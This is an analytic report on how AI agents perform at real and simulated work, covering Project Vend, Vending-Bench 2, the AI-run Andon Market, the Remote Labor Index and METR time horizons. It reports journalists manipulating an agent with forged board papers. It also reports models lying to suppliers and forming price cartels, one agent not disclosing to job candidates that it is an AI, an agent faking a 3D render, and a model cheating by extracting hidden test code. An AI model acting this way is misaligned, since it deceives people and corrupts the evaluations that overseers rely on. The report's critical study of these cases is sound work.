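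Employees noticed these mistakes early, partly because they were following the agents' conversations for fun. An ordinary business could not count on people watching its agents so closely.

### Helpful to whoever is asking

As it had after the first month, Anthropic suspected that many of these problems came from training the models to be helpful, and it compared the agents' decisions to those of a friend who just wants to be nice. In a normal chat, Claude is supposed to help the person writing to it, but in a shop, customers write most of the messages and the owner, whose money is at stake, is usually absent. An agent that tries to please whoever is writing will therefore tend to give away the owner's money.

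Anthropic's hypothesis fits the discounts and refunds well, but it fits the election less well, because there Claudius's main mistake was to believe an unsupported claim. An agent could drive a hard bargain and still obey someone who falsely claimed to be in charge. Making the model less eager to please might not fix this, but checking who is giving the orders probably would. Anthropic has not published a test of its hypothesis, such as the same shop run by a model with less training in helpfulness.

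### Three weeks at the Wall Street Journal

Anthropic's employees lost interest in tricking Claudius, so in mid-November 2025 the company lent a machine to the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*. Joanna Stern, the newspaper's technology columnist, described the result in an article that To Vima, a Greek news outlet, republished. The machine was a cabinet with a refrigerator and a touch screen. It had no sensors or locks, so Stern stocked it and recorded what was inside.

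The journalists first tested the older set-up with Claude Sonnet 3.7. Claudius was strict while only a few of them could talk to it, but it gave in more easily after nearly 70 had joined the Slack channel. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, spent more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. It then announced that everything would be free for a day. Rob Barry, the director of data journalism, told Claudius that it was breaking a company rule, which he had invented, and had to stop charging. All prices fell to zero.

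Around the same time, Claudius approved buying bottles of wine, a live fish and a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red, though the newspaper later returned the PlayStation. Claudius also told a journalist that it had left cash for her beside the machine, and Stern found her searching for the money.

After a week, Anthropic switched to a version with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour. For a while, the new version refused to lower prices or take special requests. Long then showed Claudius a PDF describing the business as a public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun for the newspaper's employees. She added forged board-meeting notes that showed the board suspending Seymour's powers and all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to Seymour, which eventually accepted it, and everything was free again.

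The newer version seems to have been better at resisting ordinary requests for lower prices, but it was no better at recognizing a false authority. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that ran the test, told Stern that the chaos was still enormous progress and that previous models would have done far worse. The newsroom test gives little support for his claim, since both versions eventually gave everything away.

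Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius lost track of its goals because its history had grown too long. Graham added that this version of Claude had fewer guardrails than the public one. Both may have contributed, but the software lacked a simpler safeguard, a block on any price below cost unless a verified manager approved it. With that block, it would not have mattered whether Claudius accepted the PDF as genuine. The test shows what happens when an agent has the final say over prices, which a business would not have to give it.

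### How people read the newsroom test

WBUR's *Letting an AI bot run a vending machine* (2025) advised people not to rush to hire an AI bot unless they wanted to lose a lot of money. Wilkins, in *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*, asked whether readers still thought AI was ready to revolutionize the economy. In his headline, he blames the new AI for the PlayStation and the fish, but Claudius ordered both while running on Sonnet 3.7, the model Anthropic used in the first month of Project Vend.

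The data blog FlowingData (2025) assumed that Anthropic had known this would happen. Anthropic had at least hoped for something like it, since it brought in the journalists to find new ways to break the system. The test is therefore poor evidence of how Claudius would do with ordinary customers, few of whom would forge board papers to get free snacks. But each time prices fell to zero, it took only one or two persistent people, and a shop open to the public would eventually have customers like them.

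The Decoder gave a more balanced account of phase two, reporting that the shop had become profitable, but in a way that exposed deep flaws in agents' autonomy.

### A simulated year of vending

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the second version of the simulation that led to Project Vend, is better suited to comparing models because each one runs the same business under the same rules. An agent starts with $500 and runs one vending machine for a simulated year. It searches for suppliers, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine from storage and sets prices. It pays $2 a day for the location and goes out of business if it misses the fee for more than ten days in a row.

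Andon Labs used its experience with real machines to make this version harder. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or try to switch the goods after agreeing on a deal. Deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers close down and unhappy customers demand refunds. One year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over several runs. Unlike in the first version, unsold stock doesn't count.

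In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $8,017.59. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro made just under $5,500. These are some of the scores from September 2026, including those in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026):

| Model | Average final balance | Compared with Opus 4.6 in February |
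|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 94% more |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 80% more |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 39% more |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 31% more |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% more |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | 32% less |

The best score has nearly doubled in seven months, which is good evidence that newer models are better at this task, though not every new model is an improvement. Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5, and Fable 5.1 made less than either. The more expensive model also isn't always worth it. Sol makes 93% as much money as Astra but costs $104 in fees per simulated year, compared with $810 for Astra.

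There also seems to be a lot of room for improvement. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 a year, four times Astra's result. The estimate does not show how a typical person would do. The scores may already be out of date, because OpenAI launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

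### Tough in the simulation, gullible in the office

The Claude models that run the simulated business are not nearly as nice as Claudius. In one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had agreed with a supplier by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower amounts. In another, it told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00 for a soda when it was paying $1.35. It also refused refunds to customers. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

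Some models also fixed prices when competing with each other. Futurism reports that Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its competitive games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in one contest, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Dishonesty does not seem necessary for a high score, because Andon Labs never caught GPT-6 Astra lying.

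This complicates Anthropic's hypothesis about helpfulness. In the simulation, the agent's instructions make its final bank balance the only measure of success. Training in helpfulness evidently does not stop Claude from pursuing that goal at other people's expense. Perhaps it is being helpful to whoever wrote the instructions. Claudius was also instructed to make a profit, but it spent months talking with friendly colleagues who wanted other things. The models in the simulation are also newer, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference.

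An agent could therefore score well in the simulation by negotiating well and still be unable to handle the newsroom. The simulated suppliers are hostile, but the agent knows that they are on the other side of a deal. The simulated customers can ask for refunds, but they still cannot haggle over prices the way Claudius's colleagues did. The published rules also describe nothing like Long's forged board papers, which made it hard to tell who was entitled to give orders.

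Some of the simulated profit might also disappear in a real business. A supplier can stop dealing with a customer who lies, people denied a refund can dispute the payment, and price-fixing can lead to prosecution. A useful next test would repeat the newsroom trial with one of the 2026 models, using the same tools and instructions.

### A real shop on Union Street

Andon Labs has since tried a bigger shop with ordinary customers. Andon Market opened on 10 April 2026 in Cow Hollow, an expensive part of San Francisco. An agent called Luna runs the shop, initially using Claude Sonnet 4.6. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a company card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026).

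Luna did much of the work of opening the shop. It found painters through the review site Yelp, gave them instructions by phone and paid them. It also advertised jobs, interviewed candidates and hired two people, though it did not always tell candidates that it was an AI. One candidate apologized for not being able to see Luna's face, and Luna replied that it didn't have one. Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer and, as Fortune (2026) reports, guarantees their pay.

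Luna was worse at choosing stock and organizing the staff. It ordered too many candles (Bloomberg, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026). Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish article that draws on *The New York Times*, reports that Luna also ordered 1,000 disposable toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then put them on sale. Mistakes in the work schedule closed the shop for several days. The goods had no price tags, so customers had to ask Luna for prices over a telephone. A mug cost $28.

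The shop had lost about $13,000 by late April, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's report. Luna calculated that it needed to make about $500 a day to break even. Rent is about $250 a day, and one employee working eight hours at the reported wage of $22 to $24 costs another $176 to $192. That leaves around $60 to $75 for everything else, which would hardly pay for the goods, so the estimate makes sense only if the $500 is what remains after paying for them.

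Luna expected to make a profit within three months, which the founders considered unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The founders seem to have been right. In September, five months after the shop opened, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) passed on a report by the local news site SFGate that there were no customers in the shop and it was losing money fast. One visit can't show how busy the shop usually is.

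This happened without anyone tricking Luna. Claudius did well with honest customers in phase two, but they were office workers who told it what they wanted, and it presumably paid far less rent than Luna. Luna had to guess what passers-by would buy. A human manager might also have lost money with the same lease, and Andon Labs has no human-run shop for comparison. The candles and the scheduling mistakes are easier to blame on the agent than the losses are.

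Luna also had trouble remembering its own decisions. In August it dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written and needed a reminder before it acted. Many managers would also have dismissed the employee, probably sooner.

The founders told Observer that they want to learn what such agents can and cannot do, and are not seeking retail profits. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except marketing for Andon Labs, and admits that his own coverage contributes to that marketing. Both accounts may be accurate, since the shop's repeated mistakes can teach Andon Labs a lot and also keep the company in the news.

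## The Remote Labor Index: paid freelance projects judged by people

In the Remote Labor Index, judges compare each piece of an agent's work with what a professional produced for the same job. Andon Labs had no such comparison for Claudius or Luna, because it never ran a shop with a human manager. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). Most of them work at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, or at Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers.

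### Where the projects come from

The index consists of 240 projects from 23 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. The projects include work in animation, architecture, product design, music, data analysis and video games. Each has a brief that describes the work, the input files needed to do it, and the finished work a professional produced.

The researchers recruited 358 experienced freelancers and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They kept 207 of these projects after removing unsuitable ones. Most of the other projects in the index came from people who had published their work elsewhere online.

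The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $633, according to the professionals' own reports. A few very large projects (one cost $22,500) pull these averages up. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. Together, the projects are worth about $144,000.

Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require a team, conversations with the client, physical labor or a long wait to see whether the work succeeded. They also left out content writing projects, because AI could already do many of them and including them would have revealed little.

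### A bathroom and six furniture layouts

In one project, a client wants a new bathroom and a better arrangement of furniture in an apartment. The client provides a scanned floor plan, photographs and some measurements. The freelancer must produce three bathroom designs, each with a 3D model and realistic images (renders) from at least three angles. The client also wants six furniture layouts, one of them with detailed plans for the lighting, electrical outlets and floor finishes. The floor plan is metric, but the layouts must be in feet and inches. Brand and Burnham report that the work took the freelancer 22 hours.

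An agent gets the same brief and files, with instructions to deliver everything and ask no questions. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows what three models produced for the project in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the bathroom, but made it with an image generator. The 3D model it submitted was misshapen and had no surface textures. Claude Fable 5 did better than the other two models, with a more accurate floor plan and a more detailed 3D model, but a client still would not have accepted its work.

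### How the judges decide

Three people judge each attempt, and the majority decides. They ask whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work and whether it is at least as good as the professional's. They forgive minor flaws in the agent's work if the professional's has similar ones. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work passes.

The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but an agent's work could meet every item on a list and still look unprofessional. So they had the judges form an overall opinion and explain it in writing. This took 11 minutes on average, partly because judges could stop as soon as they found a flaw that made the work unusable.

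Mazeika and colleagues report that the judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but agreement would be high even by chance because nearly all the work was bad. Two judges who each approved a random 3% of attempts would agree about 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²).

The researchers' other checks are more reassuring. They examined every apparent success themselves, and when they rejudged 50 random attempts, they found no success that the judges had missed. But with a sample of 50, the judges could still have wrongly rejected up to 5.8% of attempts, or about 14 in 240, so the scores at launch could be a few points too low.

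### Six projects out of 240

The highest-scoring agent at launch was Manus, a commercial product that did most of its projects in June 2025. Its work passed on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on five each, GPT-5 on four, ChatGPT agent on three and Gemini 2.5 Pro on two. These numbers are too small to rank the agents. For example, GPT-5 passed on only two projects when it ran in a different scaffold.

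The six projects Manus succeeded on had earned the original freelancers $1,720, or 1.2% of the whole set's value, so it tended to succeed on cheaper work. For one, it made two Halloween sale advertisements using the client's pictures of food. Other successes included sound effects for a retro video game, a recording with the vocals separated from the music, written reports and interactive charts.

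The researchers also sorted the problems that judges had described in about 400 evaluations. Of the agents' submissions, 46% were too poor in quality, 36% were incomplete, 18% had corrupted or unusable files, and 15% had inconsistencies, such as a house that looked different from one view to the next. A submission could have several problems. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

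Other failures were harder to spot. In an article about the index, The Washington Post (2026) examined an AI-made dashboard of data from the World Happiness Report. It looked adequate at first, but some countries had no data, text overlapped, and some legends had the wrong colors. A client who glanced at it might have accepted it and discovered the errors later.

### How 2.5% became 97%

Scale AI reported a "97.5% failure rate" when it announced the index, and concluded that the data did not support fears of imminent, widespread automation. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* then stated that AI agents "fail at 97% of real remote work tasks".

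The 97% failure rate is roughly right for the best agent of 2025 on these 240 projects, but not for remote work in general. The index leaves out most of Upwork's categories. Its projects also don't test the work of many remote employees with permanent jobs, who attend meetings, answer colleagues and look after the same systems for years.

The same article calls the 240 projects "the easy stuff" and says the researchers excluded customer service and project management because those are even harder to automate. But the researchers' reasons were mostly practical, since a fixed set of files cannot include a client to talk to or a team to manage. They excluded content writing because it was too easy for AI.

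Jason Hausenloy, one of the researchers, made a more defensible claim when he told The Washington Post that current models were "not close to being able to automate real jobs in the economy". The article appeared in January 2026, but the 2.5% it reported came from 2025 agents.

### Fable 5 and the results of July 2026

In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety published results for three newer models. These are the scores alongside two earlier ones:

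| Agent | Published | Projects completed | Automation rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 6 | 2.5% | 1% to 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | By February 2026 | 10 | 4.2% | 2% to 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 15 | 6.3% | 4% to 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 20 | 8.3% | 5% to 13% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 38 | 15.8% | 12% to 21% |

The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives the rates without confidence intervals. The table's project counts are the ones that match those rates. Its intervals are Wilson intervals, which suit small percentages, and they treat the 240 projects as a random sample of similar work. The intervals for Manus and Fable 5 are far apart, so the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 is only five projects and could easily be due to chance.

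Early reports, including Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*, gave Fable 5 a slightly higher score of 16.1%. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the judges had assessed only 218 of Fable 5's projects when the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed all the others, its score would have been 14.6%. Both percentages fit 35 successes (35/218 and 35/240).

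The Center now reports 15.8% and doesn't explain the change. This matches 38 of 240, so perhaps the judges assessed the 22 missing projects later and accepted three of them.

No model released since Fable 5 appears to have a score on the index, and in November 2026, Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page still described scores as in the low single digits. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that two newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average on tasks that Epoch AI's own staff regularly do. But Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

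The higher scores also changed how people used the index. When the Center launched a website about wages lost to AI at the end of July, it cited the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% as evidence that AI is increasingly able to automate work. It also noted that the website does not count jobs that AI creates (Center for AI Safety, *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*, 2026). Nine months earlier, the Center's partner Scale AI had used the same index to calm fears about automation. Both organizations went beyond the evidence, because completing a project is not the same as replacing the person who usually does it.

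### More time, money and software

The three models tested in July also had much better working conditions than the agents at launch:

| | At launch | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit per project | One hour in the researchers' own scaffold | 24 hours |
| Spending limit per project | $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Software | Few relevant programs installed | More than 30 professional programs |
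| Checking | No separate reviewer | A critic agent that requests revisions |

Brand and Burnham had suspected that the first tests understated what the models could do. In one of the original scaffolds, agents had to make videos with a separate Google model that was bad at displaying text. Agents at launch also spent little of their budget, averaging $2.34 per project.

By July, the Center for AI Safety was running Claude models in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex, and the agents could click and type in ordinary desktop programs. A critic opens the agents' files, compares them with the brief and sends the work back until it passes or the money runs out. The center found the critic especially useful because agents tend to overrate their own work.

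The researchers did not publish a test of an older model under the new conditions, so nobody knows how much of the increase those conditions explain. But other results suggest that the models matter a great deal. Claude Opus 4.5 had more software and a longer time limit than the agents tested at launch, yet it completed only nine projects (3.75%). Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many projects as Opus 4.8 with the same kind of scaffold. Its budget was three times as large, but the Center raised the budget because Fable 5 costs more for the same amount of text.

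If Fable 5 had spent the full $150 budget on every project, each success would have cost about $950 (150/0.158), more than the $633 the professionals charged on average. The real cost was lower because the Center set the limits so that few attempts would reach them, but it did not report the average. Someone would also have to check all the work to find the 16% that was acceptable.

### An AI judge that was too generous

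Because human judging is slow and expensive, the Center for AI Safety built an AI agent to do it. The agent opened both the AI's and the professional's files and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted how strict it was until its results for four older models matched the human judges' combined rate of 3.3%. They then used it on two models it had not seen:

| Model | Human judges | AI judge |
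|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge therefore overstated GPT-5.5's success rate by a factor of almost three and Opus 4.8's by a factor of more than two. It mostly ranked the models in the right order, which makes it useful for tracking relative progress but not for measuring how often they succeed.

The Center for AI Safety thinks the AI judge, like the agents it assesses, is bad at using professional software. This is a convincing explanation for the bathroom case, where a judge had to open the 3D model and look at its shape to notice that GPT-5.5 had faked its picture. The AI critic may also have contributed. The newer agents had revised their work until the critic accepted it, so they may have fixed the flaws an AI notices and left the ones only a person would see.

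The result is a warning about benchmarks that use AI judges, especially judges that researchers have checked only on older models. It matters less for tests like TheAgentCompany, where AI judges mostly check simple points in text. The warning also applies to businesses that plan to have one agent approve another's work, as Anthropic did when it put Seymour in charge of Claudius.

### Long projects were not harder

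METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that a model can complete at a given success rate. The measure relies on tasks being harder for models when they take people longer, which is generally true of METR's software tasks. The Center looked for this pattern in the index and instead found that models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took professionals longer.

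Marcus's argument that long tasks offer more chances for error would suggest the opposite, but the hours a person needs are a poor guide to the number of steps an agent needs. An illustrator may spend a day on a picture that an image generator produces in one step. A skilled musician can write down a melody fairly quickly, but the models still cannot do this reliably. Across such different kinds of work, the type of task probably matters more than its length.

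The evidence for a flat relationship is also weak. GPT-5.5 completed only 15 projects, so dividing them by length leaves only a handful in each group. The professionals estimated their own hours, and 16% of the projects have no recorded time. Longer projects might still be harder within a single field, such as animation, but the index has too few projects in each field to tell.

### What a high score would mean

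In February 2026, Brand and Burnham reviewed the index and two other benchmarks of paid work. The best scores then were 4% on the index, 30% on APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and law, and 74% on GDPval, OpenAI's set of tasks from 44 occupations. The gap did not surprise them, because the index has the longest projects and AI is generally worse at images and sound than at text.

Brand and Burnham doubt that a very high score on any of the three benchmarks would amount to full automation, because every task comes with complete instructions and the agent does not have to consider a company's policies or strategy. APEX-Agents deliberately includes irrelevant files, but the index and GDPval give the agent only the files it needs, while an office worker has to find them among many others. Brand and Burnham think this matters less for freelancers, who usually know little about a client's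 business.

Unlike Brand and Burnham, Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* credits the index with using underspecified project descriptions from real clients. Brand and Burnham are probably closer to the truth, since Mazeika and colleagues checked that each project's description and files contained everything necessary and asked the freelancers for anything missing. The results from CRMArena-Pro suggest that agents would do worse if they had to ask the client for some of this material.

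### Why the scores may also be too low

The index's mix of projects also makes agents look less capable than they are. Judges have to see or hear the finished work in a web browser, so the projects lean heavily towards design, video and 3D modeling. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that actual jobs on Upwork are more concentrated in software, where agents do relatively well. The same agents would probably have scored higher on a set of projects that matched those jobs and included content writing.

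Partly usable work also counts as a failure. In one project, the client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. According to Scale AI, an agent working on a similar project at launch ignored the client's picture and submitted two new rings that did not match each other. In July, Fable 5 produced a much better ring, but the prongs that hold the stone looked carelessly made. Both attempts count as zero, although a jewelry designer might well have repaired the prongs in less time than modeling the whole ring would take.

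After its first trial, METR estimated that repairing an agent's work could take less time than doing the work by hand. Nobody has published similar estimates for the Remote Labor Index, so it offers little evidence about whether agents are useful.

The comparison also slightly favors the professionals. The Remote Labor Index includes only projects that a professional had completed successfully, so the human success rate is 100% by design. Some of those professionals may have asked the client questions or revised their work after feedback. A different freelancer who got only the brief and the files, and could not ask questions, would sometimes fail too, but nobody has measured how often.

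## How long such results hold as models are replaced

The newest Remote Labor Index scores date from July 2026, and AI companies have since released several stronger models. Every study of agents ages in this way. METR's first trial and the first scores on the index both came out about four months after most of the work they measured, and people may cite a result for years afterward.

The relevant delay runs from the release of the model a study tested to the release of the best model on sale when someone cites the study. A result can still be correct after a long delay, but it then supports a claim only about old agents, not about agents in general.

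### A trade report from January 2026

On 26 January 2026, TechCentral.ie's *AI fails as autonomous employee in simulated company experiment* presented TheAgentCompany as evidence that "current AI" struggles with complex office work. It reported that the best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished 24% of the benchmark's tasks, and it named GPT-4o among the other models. It didn't mention that these results were from December 2024.

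AI companies had released many newer models by then:

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 came out between February and May 2025.
- GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September.
- GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December, and Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash were also available by January 2026.

The delay was therefore at least a year. Xu and colleagues had themselves raised the best score to 30.3%, and GPT-5 had reached 40.0% in a later test by another team. TechCentral.ie's conclusion that human judgment would remain indispensable in any workplace "for the foreseeable future" may be true, but a 2024 score is weak support for a forecast made in 2026.

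### How often the lead changes

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-4 led it for about a year after its release in March 2023, and according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), no model has led for as long since. OpenAI's o1 came closest, with a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and the middle of 2026, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. At that rate, the lead changes hands about seven times in the year after a result is obtained.

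This count doesn't measure how much better each new leader was, and some may have led by a fraction of a point. Many companies also don't use the leading model. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, so an older result may still be a fair guide for a company that uses a Chinese model.

The pace of improvement may also be increasing. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded in November 2026 that test scores there were rising very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI was helping with the research. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

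### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete (usually half the time), gives a better idea of how much the models have improved. METR pays experienced professionals to attempt software tasks and averages the times of the successful attempts. It then runs an agent on each task six times and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

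Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%.

Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours. Its chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest.

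Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these rounded estimates:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold per year (2^(12/7)). Growth has been faster recently, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase per year, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). So if a software result is a year out of date, the best agents can probably handle tasks three to ten times as long as the agents in the study could.

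### Why METR distrusts values above 16 hours

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes. The version of the test introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). Only five take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. If a model solves most of those five, the test can hardly distinguish a horizon of 20 hours from one of 200. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it reported a horizon of at least 16 hours and warned that higher values were unreliable. Even the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

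Cheating made it harder to measure how long a task a model can complete, known as its time horizon. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same scaffold. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) gives three possible time horizons for the model: about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these numbers robust.

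The growth rate is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make each horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. An error that changes every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the growth rate.

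In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. METR also tested work that requires judgment, where Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports much weaker results. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

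The trend is also a poor basis for updating results from other kinds of work. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) puts time horizons 40 to 100 times lower for tasks where the model must operate a computer by looking at the screen. Trouble with office websites or 3D software may therefore not have disappeared as quickly as trouble with code.

### First and latest scores

Two newer benchmarks show how scores have changed since the studies that skeptics usually cite. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, January 2026) presents a benchmark of 480 tasks written by investment bankers, consultants and lawyers. The agent has to find what it needs among an average of 166 files, and most tasks would take a professional one to two hours. Agents' Last Exam covers a wider range of professional work, from parsing company accounts to laying out circuit boards. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last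 Exam v1.1* lists scores on 122 public tasks, which programs grade against hidden reference answers.

| Test | First result | Latest result | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | 24.0%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, December 2024 | 48.0%, Claude Opus 4.1, October 2025 | A list of the right tools; new wording and graders for some tasks |
| CRMArena-Pro, one message, consumer firm | 58.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | 57.1%, Qwen3-4B, 2025 | Training on similar questions |
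| CRMArena-Pro, several messages, business firm | 35.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | None | |
| METR's trial | 19% more time, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, early 2025 | 18% less (returning developers) or 4% less (new ones), from August 2025 | More agents, lower pay, missing developers and tasks |
| Project Vend | Loss of about 20% in a month, Claude Sonnet 3.7, 2025 | Few weeks with a loss, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5, late 2025 | Better tools, fixed procedures, less haggling |
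| Remote Labor Index | 2.5%, Manus, October 2025 | 15.8%, Claude Fable 5, July 2026 | More time, money and software; an AI critic |
| APEX-Agents | 24.0%, Gemini 3 Flash, January 2026 | 30%, February 2026 | Unknown |
| Agents' Last Exam | 24.0%, June 2026 | 45.9%, Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026 | New version of the task set |

Most of the results improved, but in every case where the details are known, something besides the model also changed. The table therefore overstates how much of the improvement came from the models alone.

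Newer models do better on agent tasks even when the test stays the same. On version 1.1 of Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol, from June 2026, completed 30.3% of the tasks in OpenAI's Codex scaffold. The later GPT-6 Astra completed 42.6% of the same tasks in the same scaffold, a gain of 15 tasks. GPT-5.5 was also more accurate than GPT-5.2 on the same airline tasks from τ-bench.

Newer agents also get further on the tasks they fail. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 77.4% on Agents' Last Exam with partial credit, which means it earned about 58% of the credit on an average unfinished task. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 26% on such tasks in TheAgentCompany. The two benchmarks divide their tasks differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a person would often have less left to fix.

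### The case for ignoring old failures

Defenders of agents argue that a failure shows only what one model could not do in one scaffold. Better models arrive every few months, and scores usually rise when somebody repeats a test. These defenders conclude that anyone deciding whether to use an agent now should look at current agents and ignore a failure from 2024.

This is a good argument against TechCentral.ie's use of the 24% figure. It doesn't show that present agents are ready, though, since a score can rise a lot and still be low. Fable 5 completed more than six times as many freelance projects as Manus but still failed 84% of the projects. Newer models also aren't better at everything. In the vending simulation, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 made less money than Opus 5.

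Skeptics can also reply that scores start low again whenever researchers write a new benchmark. In November 2026, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a set of tasks from areas such as chip design, law and trading, on which the best model scored 12%. Snorkel AI lists a top score of 15.8% for building financial models in spreadsheets and 21.2% for a set of workplace tasks. There is still a lot of work that the newest agents can't do.

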